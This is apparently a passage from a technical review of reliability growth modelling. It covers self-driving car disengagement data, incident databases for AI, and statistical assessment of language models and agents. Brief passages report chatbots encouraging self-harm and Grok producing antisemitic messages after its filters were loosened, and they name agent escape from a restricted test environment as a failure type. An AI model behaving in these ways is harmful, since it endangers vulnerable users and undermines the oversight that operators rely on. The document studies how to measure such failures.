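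Zhao and colleagues applied eight growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, reported over 51 months. They saw no way to choose a model in advance, because outsiders know so little about how the cars learn. Instead, they used each model to predict the median number of miles from each disengagement to the next, and scored the forecasts as Abdel-Ghaly had done.

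The growth models gave clearly different predictions. Of the five plotted, Goel–Okumoto was the most optimistic, while Littlewood's 1981 model and Littlewood–Verrall were the more pessimistic ones. The u-plots showed that most of the forecasts were biased. Musa and Okumoto's model had the best-calibrated forecasts.

Recalibration removed most of the bias and brought the forecasts closer together. It also made the Musa–Okumoto forecasts slightly too pessimistic, a known side effect of recalibrating forecasts that need little correction. Four of the five models then roughly agreed, but Goel–Okumoto was still more optimistic, and its prequential likelihood declined steadily relative to theirs after the 400th disengagement. Zhao and colleagues therefore relied on the other four, which predicted a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

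The main weakness is in the data. Waymo's record gave only the number of disengagements and miles in each month, but the software required the distance between consecutive disengagements. Zhao and colleagues therefore placed each month's disengagements at random points along that month's miles. Because there were about ten disengagements a month on average, nearly all the distances they analysed were simulated.

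If a bad update had caused five disengagements in one afternoon, the simulation would have spread them over the whole month, so the u-plots cannot show whether real disengagements came in clusters. Zhao and colleagues repeated the simulation to see if the results changed, but every repetition assumed a constant rate within each month. The monthly totals are real, though, so the evidence that some growth models were too optimistic or pessimistic over several years is sounder than the evidence about individual intervals.

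### Two years of dated events

From December 2017 the reports gave the date of each disengagement and the car involved. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed the first two years of these records for four companies that had tested extensively:

| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Miles per disengagement |
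|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,000 | 12,100 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,279,000 | 8,300 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191,000 | 4,400 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98,000 | 1,700 |

Waymo's average provides a rough check on the earlier forecast. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, a mean of 12,100 miles between them corresponds to a median of about 8,400, slightly above the forecast range. The check is only partly independent because the two records probably overlap.

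Hong and colleagues modeled disengagements as a Poisson process. A car's expected number of disengagements on a given day is the miles it drove that day multiplied by a rate that depends on the date, which stands for the state of the software. The companies reported miles only by month, so the researchers assumed that each car drove the same distance every day of the month.

They fitted three growth curves, Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull, and compared them by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Gompertz was best for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI and Musa–Okumoto for Zoox. These rankings mean little, because Waymo's three scores were within one point of each other, too close to favour any curve, and the best Musa–Okumoto curve for Zoox was a constant rate.

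A more flexible curve, made of smoothly joined pieces, scored much better than all three growth curves for Waymo and Pony AI. That suggests their rates rose and fell in ways the growth curves could not match. Waymo's fitted Gompertz curve rises from about 0.076 to 0.094 disengagements per thousand miles over the first eight months and then falls to 0.056, although the data leave the early rise uncertain.

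Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall. Pony AI improved the most, with its fitted rate falling from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.1. But all of Pony AI's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. The fall may partly reflect what those two cars were doing, and 43 events are too few to tell.

The study also tested whether some cars were more prone to disengagements than others in the same fleet and found no sign of it, as one would expect if the cars run the same software. Hong and colleagues chose the curves by how well they fitted the events already on record and, unlike Zhao and colleagues, did not test any forecasts.

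### When counts vary too much

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, returned to the same two years with a simpler method. They used the cleaned records from a public repository that *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes. For each company, they assumed that

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

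The parameter β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate per mile. If β is −0.05, the rate falls by about 5 per cent a month.

A Poisson process also determines how much the counts should vary around the expected number, because their variance equals their mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so its counts should typically have been within about three of the expected number. Real counts often vary more, which statisticians call overdispersion. This may happen because one fault causes several disengagements before anyone repairs it, or because the whole fleet spends a month on harder roads.

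Pan and colleagues measured the excess by comparing each month's count y with its expected value μ:

φ = Σ [(y − μ)²/μ] / (number of months − 2)

The 2 is the number of fitted parameters. If the counts follow a Poisson process, φ should be close to 1. For Waymo it was 2.03. With 24 months of data, a Poisson process would produce a value that high about three times in 1,000.

Overdispersion makes a trend less certain, because a few unusually good months near the end can look like steady improvement. Pan and colleagues allowed for it by multiplying the standard error of β by √φ, which raised the error from 0.011 to 0.016 for Waymo. The last column of the table gives β as a yearly change, with approximate 95 per cent limits in brackets.

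| Company | β (corrected standard error) | φ | Change in the rate over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 (0.016) | 2.03 | −22% (−47% to +13%) |
| Cruise | −0.072 (0.012) | 1.09 | −58% (−68% to −44%) |
| Pony AI | −0.146 (0.042) | 2.99 | −83% (−94% to −53%) |
| Zoox | +0.008 (0.023) | 1.12 | +10% (−36% to +89%) |

Waymo's trend was marginal even before the correction. If there were no real trend, a slope at least that far from zero would have had about a 6 per cent chance of appearing, and the correction raised that chance to about 19 per cent. Pan and colleagues concluded that Waymo should continue monitoring and not report progress. But the data are also consistent with a fall of almost half in a year, so they do not show that Waymo's cars had stopped improving.

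Multiplying by √φ does not explain the extra variation. Permanent differences between cars are an unlikely cause, because Hong and colleagues found none. Changes that affected the whole fleet, such as new software or new routes, are more plausible. If bad months tend to follow bad months, even the corrected limits may be too narrow.

### The following year

*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives the miles per disengagement for December 2019 to November 2020, the year after the data end, so these trends can be tested as forecasts. The table compares the figures with two simple forecasts. One uses the average of the previous two years, and the other extends the slopes that Pan and colleagues fitted, assuming that each company drove about the same distance every month.

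| | Two-year average | Trend extended | Reported for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12,100 | 18,000 | 29,945 |
| Cruise | 8,300 | 33,000 | 28,520 |

The trend gave a more accurate forecast than the average for both companies. Its forecast for Cruise was about 16 per cent too high. Waymo's trend was not statistically significant, and the company's distance between disengagements grew far more than the trend predicted. Two companies in one year are a very small test, and a company can also raise its miles per disengagement by driving on easier roads.

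### A driver's decision

Many disengagements happen because a test driver decides to take over. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the disengagement rate to measure safety is wrong and could be dangerous, because it rewards companies for reducing disengagements even if the cars become no safer. Their follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), separates "passive" disengagements, which the car's systems start when they detect a problem, from "active" ones. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites evidence that automated disengagements became rarer with experience while the rate of manual ones stayed high, which it attributes to drivers' lack of trust in the cars.

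If drivers trusted the cars more, the disengagement rate would fall, but testing could become more dangerous. Suppose a car makes one hazardous error every 10,000 miles, and its driver catches nine errors out of ten and also takes over twice per 10,000 miles as a precaution. The rate is then 2.9 disengagements per 10,000 miles. If the driver comes to trust the car, catches only seven errors out of ten and takes over as a precaution half as often, the rate falls to 1.7. This is a 41 per cent drop, but the car is unchanged and three times as many hazardous errors go uncorrected.

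Zhao and colleagues consider this a real risk because better software may make drivers less attentive. A hazardous error that nobody notices does not appear in the record.

A rising rate is just as hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, points out that Nuro's cars went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, but it reported 244. Chance cannot explain a difference that large. Worse software, harder routes and more cautious drivers could each have caused it, and the totals do not show which. The DMV says that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

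### Planning tests

Disengagement data can still help a company plan its tests, because a test manager needs to know how many interruptions to expect, whatever their cause. If the median distance to the next disengagement is 7,500 miles and the rate is constant, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a month will have about nine a month on average. Zhao and colleagues recommend growth models for this purpose, but not for deciding whether a car is safe, since no trend can show that the latest software change is safe. They suggest that the forecasts could at least inform an assessor's prior beliefs about the current version.

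In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) used Waymo's two-year record to design pass-or-fail tests for fleets. The planner chooses how many cars to test, for how long, and how many disengagements to allow. The test can pass a poor fleet by luck or fail a good one.

A simplified example shows how these risks depend on the length of the test. One disengagement per 10,000 miles is unacceptable here, and one per 25,000 is good:

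| Miles driven in the test | Disengagements allowed | Chance that the unacceptable fleet passes | Chance that the good fleet fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 7% | 21% |
| 200,000 | 13 | 7% | 3% |

Doubling the distance greatly reduces the chance of rejecting a good fleet without raising the chance of accepting a poor one. If the rate is constant, only the total distance matters, regardless of the number of cars.

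Zheng and colleagues use the past record to judge which rates are plausible, and look for plans that balance the two risks against the cost of a longer test. They also offer a version for cars whose software improves during the test. That version is riskier because the company usually wants to demonstrate reliability over a period longer than the test, so a fleet could pass partly because of improvements that the growth curve predicts but nobody has yet observed.

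### New definitions in 2025 and 2026

California has abandoned disengagement reporting. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted the most significant update to its rules since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018, according to a briefing paper for the California State Assembly (2026). Under the new rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must report system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. Some provisions took effect at once and others later.

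The closest replacement for a disengagement is a system failure during which a test driver takes over. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines this failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Precautionary takeovers no longer count. The DMV made the change after companies asked for it and concluded that the old reports had provided no meaningful insight into safety.

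The DMV now describes the old rule as covering every exit from autonomous mode, including routine ones, but the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If companies were also unsure what to count, some of the differences between their records may have come from different readings of the rule.

Joining the old record to the new one would create a false trend. For example, a fleet might drive the same distance every month and have ten disengagements a month, four of them system failures. If the rules change after a year so that only system failures count, the monthly count drops to four. An analyst who fitted both years together with the formula that Pan and colleagues used would get a β of about −0.055, an apparent improvement of more than 5 per cent a month. The fitted curve would predict about 29 events for the third year, but the fleet would have 48 because the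 cars have not changed.

The safest remedy is to start a new record, although it would at first contain too few events for a growth model. The old reports also describe each cause, so researchers could try to pick out the earlier disengagements that meet the new definition, but the descriptions are brief and were written for a different purpose.

Even under the old rules, the record did not always cover the same kind of driving. Companies did not have to report disengagements when operating under a deployment permit (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026). When a company moved an established service from testing to deployment, the record no longer included that service's miles, and the remaining tests may have been in harder or less familiar places. Total test mileage also fluctuated. It fell from more than 9 million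 miles to 4.5 million in the year to November 2024 (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025) and was above 9 million again a year later.

The new rules fill some of these gaps. They require companies to report miles for deployed cars as well as test cars, and to state the software version of each test car when they apply for a permit. If companies also reported every later version, analysts could compare failure rates before and after an update.

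The federal government changed its definitions too. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, covers crashes in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. A crash that causes only property damage counts if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Otherwise it counts only in certain circumstances, such as when no other vehicle was involved.

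FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) lists the $1,000 threshold among the changes. Companies also no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported. The number of reports could therefore fall in June 2025 even if the number of crashes stayed the same. NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the amendment separately, which makes it harder to combine them by mistake.

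Under the federal order, companies report crashes but not miles driven. California's new rules, as the DMV proposed them in February 2026, call for crash reports that match the federal definition and for mileage from both testing and deployment, so analysts should be able to calculate crash rates for the state. In a driverless car, a crash does not depend on whether a test driver chose to intervene. But crashes are much rarer than disengagements, so a trend will take longer to appear, and Pan and colleagues advise against combining the two to get a larger sample.

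## 2020 to 2026: AI incident reports and failures of AI agents

Public evidence about failures of most AI systems other than self-driving cars consists mainly of incident reports. These reports describe cases where a system caused or nearly caused harm, but they seldom include how much people had used it.

### How an incident enters a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2020. Volunteers submit reports, and human editors decide whether AI was involved closely enough to count as an incident and which reports describe the same event. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The number had stayed below 100 a year until 2022.

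According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, just 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each. Most of these contributors send in news articles they happen to read. If a few of the busiest stopped, the count could fall even if AI systems caused as much harm as before.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies on software instead of volunteers. A news service supplies articles grouped by event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and everything else. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents, compared with 1,460 in the AIID. At the start of 2026 it was adding an average of 326 a month, nearly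 as many as the AIID recorded in all of 2025.

Some of these entries are duplicates. The monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it can count a lawsuit filed months after an accident as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

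In the AIID, a single entry can cover thousands of cases. The same search found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they covered rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries account for nearly all the increase. One of them reports a statement by OpenAI about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

### Three reasons for a count to rise

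The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

incidents recorded = exposure × failures per use × share reported

The AIID's count rose by 55 per cent from 2024 to 2025. If incidents occur independently, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a million times, so at least one of the three quantities almost certainly changed. The count does not show which. All the combinations in this table lead to the same 55 per cent rise:

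| Use | Share reported | Failures per use |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 55% more |
| Up 20% | Unchanged | 29% more |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 22% fewer |
| Unchanged | Up 55% | No change |
| Doubled | Up 50% | 48% fewer |

The share of AI harms that are reported can change a great deal without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, 1.6 per cent of harms would reach the database. If that proportion rose to 54 per cent, the count would grow by 59 per cent with no increase in harm.

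*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the AIID's totals of 149, 233 and 362 for the years 2023 to 2025 as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than they can make it safe. It adds that the totals are severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious events. The totals are probably much too low, but underreporting distorts their percentage growth only if the share of harms reported changes. If one harm in fifty reached the database every year, the percentage growth would still be correct.

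The rise is also weak evidence that safety work is falling behind. If use doubled and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, total harm rose by 55 per cent while the average use became safer. That would be a deterioration in total harm but an improvement for someone deciding whether to use a particular system.

### A forecast for 2025

In November 2025 a small research project published forecasts of the AIID's yearly totals. It fitted a Poisson regression, in which the expected count depends on the year, and gave recent years more weight. Its method also scales up the incidents already on record for an unfinished year. The median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, and the project had tested the method on the three previous years:

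| Year | Forecast | Count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | −7% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | −19% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | −5% |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | −17% |

The first three counts come from the project's data and the last from Stanford HAI. For 2024, the project counted 215 incidents and Stanford HAI counted 233. The project's count may be lower because the project could use only incidents that someone had classified by type of risk.

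A much simpler rule, repeating the previous year's growth rate, was slightly more accurate than the project's forecast for 2025. The count in the project's data grew by 44 per cent from 2023 to 2024, and the same growth the next year would have given 310 incidents. For the three earlier years, the project's average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a baseline that combined a three-year average with recent growth.

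All four forecasts were too low. If each count had an even chance of falling above the forecast, this would happen one time in 16, so it could be bad luck. Recalibration could correct a consistent error, but four predictions are far too few to estimate the correction.

The project chose the width of its 90 per cent intervals so that they would contain all three test counts, after narrower intervals missed the count for 2023. It then described the intervals as well calibrated because they contained all three. This would have been weak evidence even without the tuning, since intervals with only a 70 per cent chance of containing each count would contain all three about a third of the time.

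A u-plot would hardly help with only three predictions, because the Kolmogorov distance must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. That requires all three counts to fall in the top 29 per cent of their predicted distributions, or all three in the bottom 29 per cent, so badly biased forecasts could still pass.

The project also forecast a median of 1,902 incidents for 2030. Its method adjusts the forecasts to prevent the total from falling, so continued growth is partly an assumption.

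### Comparing an incident database with a debugging record

Growth models were designed for records of one program under test. The AIID covers every kind of AI system, so its yearly total can rise even while each product improves. Suppose each new product causes ten incidents in its first year, five in its second and two in its third. If companies launch 10 products in one year, 20 in the next and 40 in the third, the yearly totals are 100, 250 and 520.

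A growth model also needs a fixed definition of failure. Many AI incidents are not failures in the software sense, because the system did what its user wanted. In one of Stanford HAI's examples, romance scammers used AI-generated videos to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong. Malicious use made up 83 of the 215 incidents in the forecasting project's data for 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) describes a debate in 2024 over which incidents count as "serious", which ended without an agreed standard.

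Nobody knows the exposure behind the AIID's totals, and cars, chatbots and face-recognition systems have no common unit of use. Use has also changed over time. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. The operational profile changed too, as people began to use chatbots for different purposes. The share of American adults who had asked one for health information doubled in a year, to 32 per cent.

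Counts of AI incidents depend on reporting by journalists and volunteers, much as counts of vulnerabilities depend on how many people are searching. Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so the latest year's count is the least complete and recent growth looks smaller than it is. New laws may not help much, because the European Union's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, but neither requires the authorities to publish the reports.

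Growth models assume that repairs follow failures, but a failure can also follow a change to the software. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler shortly after an update had relaxed its safety filters. xAI then removed the messages and temporarily suspended the chatbot's text replies, but an analyst could not tell from a news report that week whether the eventual repair worked. In the romance scams, the developers may have had no fault to repair.

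Finally, scoring predictions requires enough events. The 362 incidents of 2025 would be plenty if they came from one system. Narrowing them to one kind of harm from one kind of product may leave only three, as the search for self-harm cases did. Predicting the yearly total instead gives only one prediction to score each year. Even with monthly totals, collecting as many predictions as Abdel-Ghaly scored on Musa's System 1 would take more than eight years.

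The AIID as a whole meets none of these conditions. Forecasts of its totals may still help people such as its editors, who need to know how many incidents to expect, but such forecasts are weak evidence of how reliable AI systems are.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues accept that raw incident counts combine the effects of exposure, reporting and harm per use, and they try to estimate harm and exposure from other sources. In their method, the analyst first writes a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then looks for a direct measurement of each quantity. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate.

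The method next compares the growth of harm with the growth of exposure. When exposure is rising, the risk is "escalating" if harm per use is also rising and "mitigating" if harm per use is falling. Two more categories cover falling exposure.

Their main example concerns conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
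| Conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

The total number of harmful responses rose but the rate per conversation fell, so Mengesha and colleagues class the risk as "mitigating". They give that category a weight of 59 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for "escalating" and 32 per cent for "no clear answer".

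The two estimates are less separate than the method suggests. Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests of successive ChatGPT versions. By their reading, that share was about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. The estimated fall in harm per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from these tests, whose results they also apply to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI ran the tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the share of bad responses was probably lower in ordinary use than in the tests in both years. The trend is more reliable than the totals if the difference between tests and ordinary use stayed about the same.

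The incident databases had almost no effect on this result. They supplied only a lower bound on the amount of harm, and even the highest estimate from the AIID, about 110,000 conversations, is a small fraction of 4 million.

Mengesha and colleagues abstained on cyberattacks and deepfake scams because attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attacks mostly go unreported. The researchers could classify fraud with cloned voices only by measuring exposure across a broad population instead of among the people fraudsters had targeted, which they call a weak denominator. Their willingness to abstain is a strength, because a curve fitted to a list of incident dates will usually produce a forecast even when the data are poor.

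OECD researchers found that incidents made up a stable share of AI-related events in the news, which suggests that the rising count of incidents partly reflects growing coverage of AI in general. However, the number of AI-related events in the news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. If use grew faster than coverage, a stable share would mean fewer incidents per use.

Surveys do not depend on journalists. In one by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8 per cent in 2024 and did not change in 2025. Among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The AIID's count, by contrast, rose by 55 per cent, but the survey does not show how much more each organisation was using AI.

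Pan and colleagues take the strictest view. They would use accounts of incidents to classify the causes of failure, but not to calculate rates. The chatbot example fits this view because its rates came from OpenAI's tests and usage figures.

### What the logs of an AI agent could add

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps. It calls software tools, such as a search engine or a company database, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Its operator can log every call and so measure exposure exactly.

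Pan and colleagues propose that operators define a failure in advance, such as an unsafe tool call or an escape from a restricted test environment. Operators would record each failure, the exposure (hours worked or tool calls made), and the versions of the agent, its tools, its memory and the rules that limit its actions. Operators could then analyse these records with the same Poisson processes that Pan and colleagues used for disengagements. But Pan and colleagues know of no public field record of this kind. Benchmarks show how agents fail on simulated tasks, and neither a registry of agent incidents nor the AIID records exposure.

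Even a complete log contains only the failures that people or automated checks detect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites experiments in which people overlooked some of a language model's wrong answers, particularly to difficult questions. Language models used to judge other models' answers are also biased, for example towards long answers. The recorded failure rate therefore depends on the share of failures detected. If an operator's checks improve from catching 80 per cent of failures to catching 90 per cent, the recorded rate rises by an eighth although the agent is unchanged.

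Repairing an AI system often means retraining it. Pan and colleagues summarise an experiment by Faddi and colleagues (2025), who trained a neural network to classify small photographs and attacked it with slightly altered images. They counted its mistakes as they retrained it, then fitted growth models that also included the training settings, the mix of attacks and the amount of alteration. This extra information helped the models fit the number of mistakes.

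Retraining can also make a network worse at something it already did well. In the experiment, accuracy could fall during retraining before it recovered, and most growth models cannot represent such a drop. The experimenters chose the attacks that caused the failures, so the results do not show how often the classifier would fail in ordinary use. The classifier also had no tools or memory. The experiment supports using growth models to track controlled retraining, but modeling the reliability of an agent at work is much harder.

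### Markov chains and the Goel–Okumoto curve

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models each run in an agent's logs as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of moving to any other state depends only on the current state. The states might be planning, calling a tool and retrying, and every run ends in either success or fatal failure.

The simplest chain has one working state. At each step the agent succeeds with probability μ, fails for good with probability ε, or carries on. The chance that it succeeds within d steps is

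R(d) = μ/(μ + ε) × [1 − (1 − μ − ε)^d]

If μ is 0.05 and ε is 0.005, the agent has a 62 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 steps and a 91 per cent chance with no step limit.

When both probabilities are very small and failure is much rarer than success, the formula approaches

R(d) = 1 − e^(−μd)

This is the Goel–Okumoto curve with a = 1 and b = μ. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* says the result explains when classical growth models are meaningful for agents. But Goel and Okumoto's curve flattens because programmers are removing faults, while the agent's curve flattens because most runs have already succeeded. Nothing is repaired between runs, so each run starts with the same probabilities as the last. Fatal failures also disappear in this limit. The result therefore gives no reason to expect an agent's failure rate to follow a Goel–Okumoto trend from month to month.

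The chain is more useful for relating the scores that developers publish. If an agent completes a task 72 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 19 per cent chance of succeeding all five times. If the agent instead always succeeds on 72 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest, both chances are 72 per cent. A large gap between the observed rate of five successes and the 19 per cent that independence implies suggests that the attempts share a cause of success or failure.

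The developers of the method tested it on artificial logs for seven types of agent. For each type, they generated 400 runs, fitted a chain to half of them and predicted how quickly the other half would succeed. The predicted and observed curves differed by at most 5.3 percentage points. However, the logs came from Markov chains, so the test shows only that the method can recover a chain when one exists. The developers did not apply it to real agents because the available logs lacked suitable descriptions of each step.

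In another test, they generated 15 sets of runs in which the next step depended on the previous step as well as the current one, which breaks the chain's main assumption. All 15 passed a check that compared only the distribution of completion times, but failed a second check based on the order of the steps. The u-plot shares the first check's weakness, and Miller's forecaster had passed the u-plot in a similar way.

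### Different users and longer conversations

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the standard definition of software reliability to language models. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it will complete a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. Their method divides tasks into areas such as coding and law, then into narrower topics. Results on one topic inform the estimates for related topics. The method also accepts a range of prior beliefs and shows how much the conclusions depend on them.

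The operational profile can matter more than the average score. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9 per cent of the questions correctly in one set of reading exercises and 55.2 per cent in another. The table applies those scores to two invented users:

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions from the easier set | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a correct answer to the next question | 87% | 59% |
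| Chance of ten correct answers in a row | 26% | 0.5% |

Zhao argues from differences like these that a language model's reliability can be defined only for particular users with particular requirements. Zhao also cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An assessor therefore needs to know how users format their prompts as well as what they ask. Zhao proposes this as a research programme and has not tested the whole approach in operation.

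The calculation for ten correct answers in a row assumes that the tasks are independent, which may be true if each begins in a new conversation. In a long conversation, an early mistake can lead to more. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) account for this with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the conversation is in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own chance of success, and that the state can change after every task. They estimate the states from the order of successes and failures.

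They tested the method with models from Anthropic and OpenAI on four sets of benchmark questions, arranged into long sessions. The results suggest that estimates may be overconfident if they ignore the dependence between results in the same session. Suppose an assessor has 2,000 results from 100 conversations of 20 tasks each, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two results in the same conversation. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, times what it would be for independent tasks, so the 2,000 results carry about as much information as 690 independent ones.

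A benchmark session is an imperfect substitute for a real conversation, in which the user's next question depends on the last answer. The study also covers changes within a session, whereas a growth model describes changes from one repair to the next.

### New versions

Zhao recommends that every claim about reliability name a frozen version of the service. The version includes the language model, its instructions, the documents it can search, its filters and the software that routes requests. A change to any of these can make earlier evidence less relevant. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

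Testing one version thoroughly can take months. In Zhao's invented example, a company wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of its customer-support conversations end in a serious failure. The estimate is 1.8 per cent, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9 per cent. If the estimate stayed the same, the company would need about 1,500 independent conversations to bring the limit below 2.5 per cent. With experts checking 300 conversations a month, that would take five months. If the company changed its service every month, it would never have enough evidence about any one version.

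Fitting a growth model to several versions together uses all the data, but it can make a single improvement look like a continuing trend. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 tool calls a week. The first version causes 50 failures a week for three weeks, and the second causes 20 a week for the next three. The log-linear formula that Pan and colleagues used for disengagements shows failures falling by about 20 per cent a week. It predicts 54 failures over the following six weeks, but there will be about 120 if the second version stays in service unchanged.

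On Mengesha and colleagues' reading of OpenAI's self-harm tests, the share of bad responses also changed in steps. Nobody could have used the first 19 months of results to predict the fall from 60 to 20 per cent. The share later fell to 8 per cent, but two improvements are too few to test whether each release cuts it by about two-thirds, which would put the next release at about 3 per cent.

Pan and colleagues would include the version in the analysis, so that each version can have its own failure rate. This prevents the false trend and lets operators check whether an update helped. The analysis still cannot give the failure rate of a version nobody has used yet. To forecast that rate, an analyst must assume the next update will resemble earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with the latest repair.

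Some agents change without a new release because they store what they learn from their work. Pan and colleagues advise operators to treat each lasting change that an agent makes to itself as a repair, with a version number and independent tests. If an agent changed itself after every task, the log would contain only one task per version, so no version would have its own failure history.
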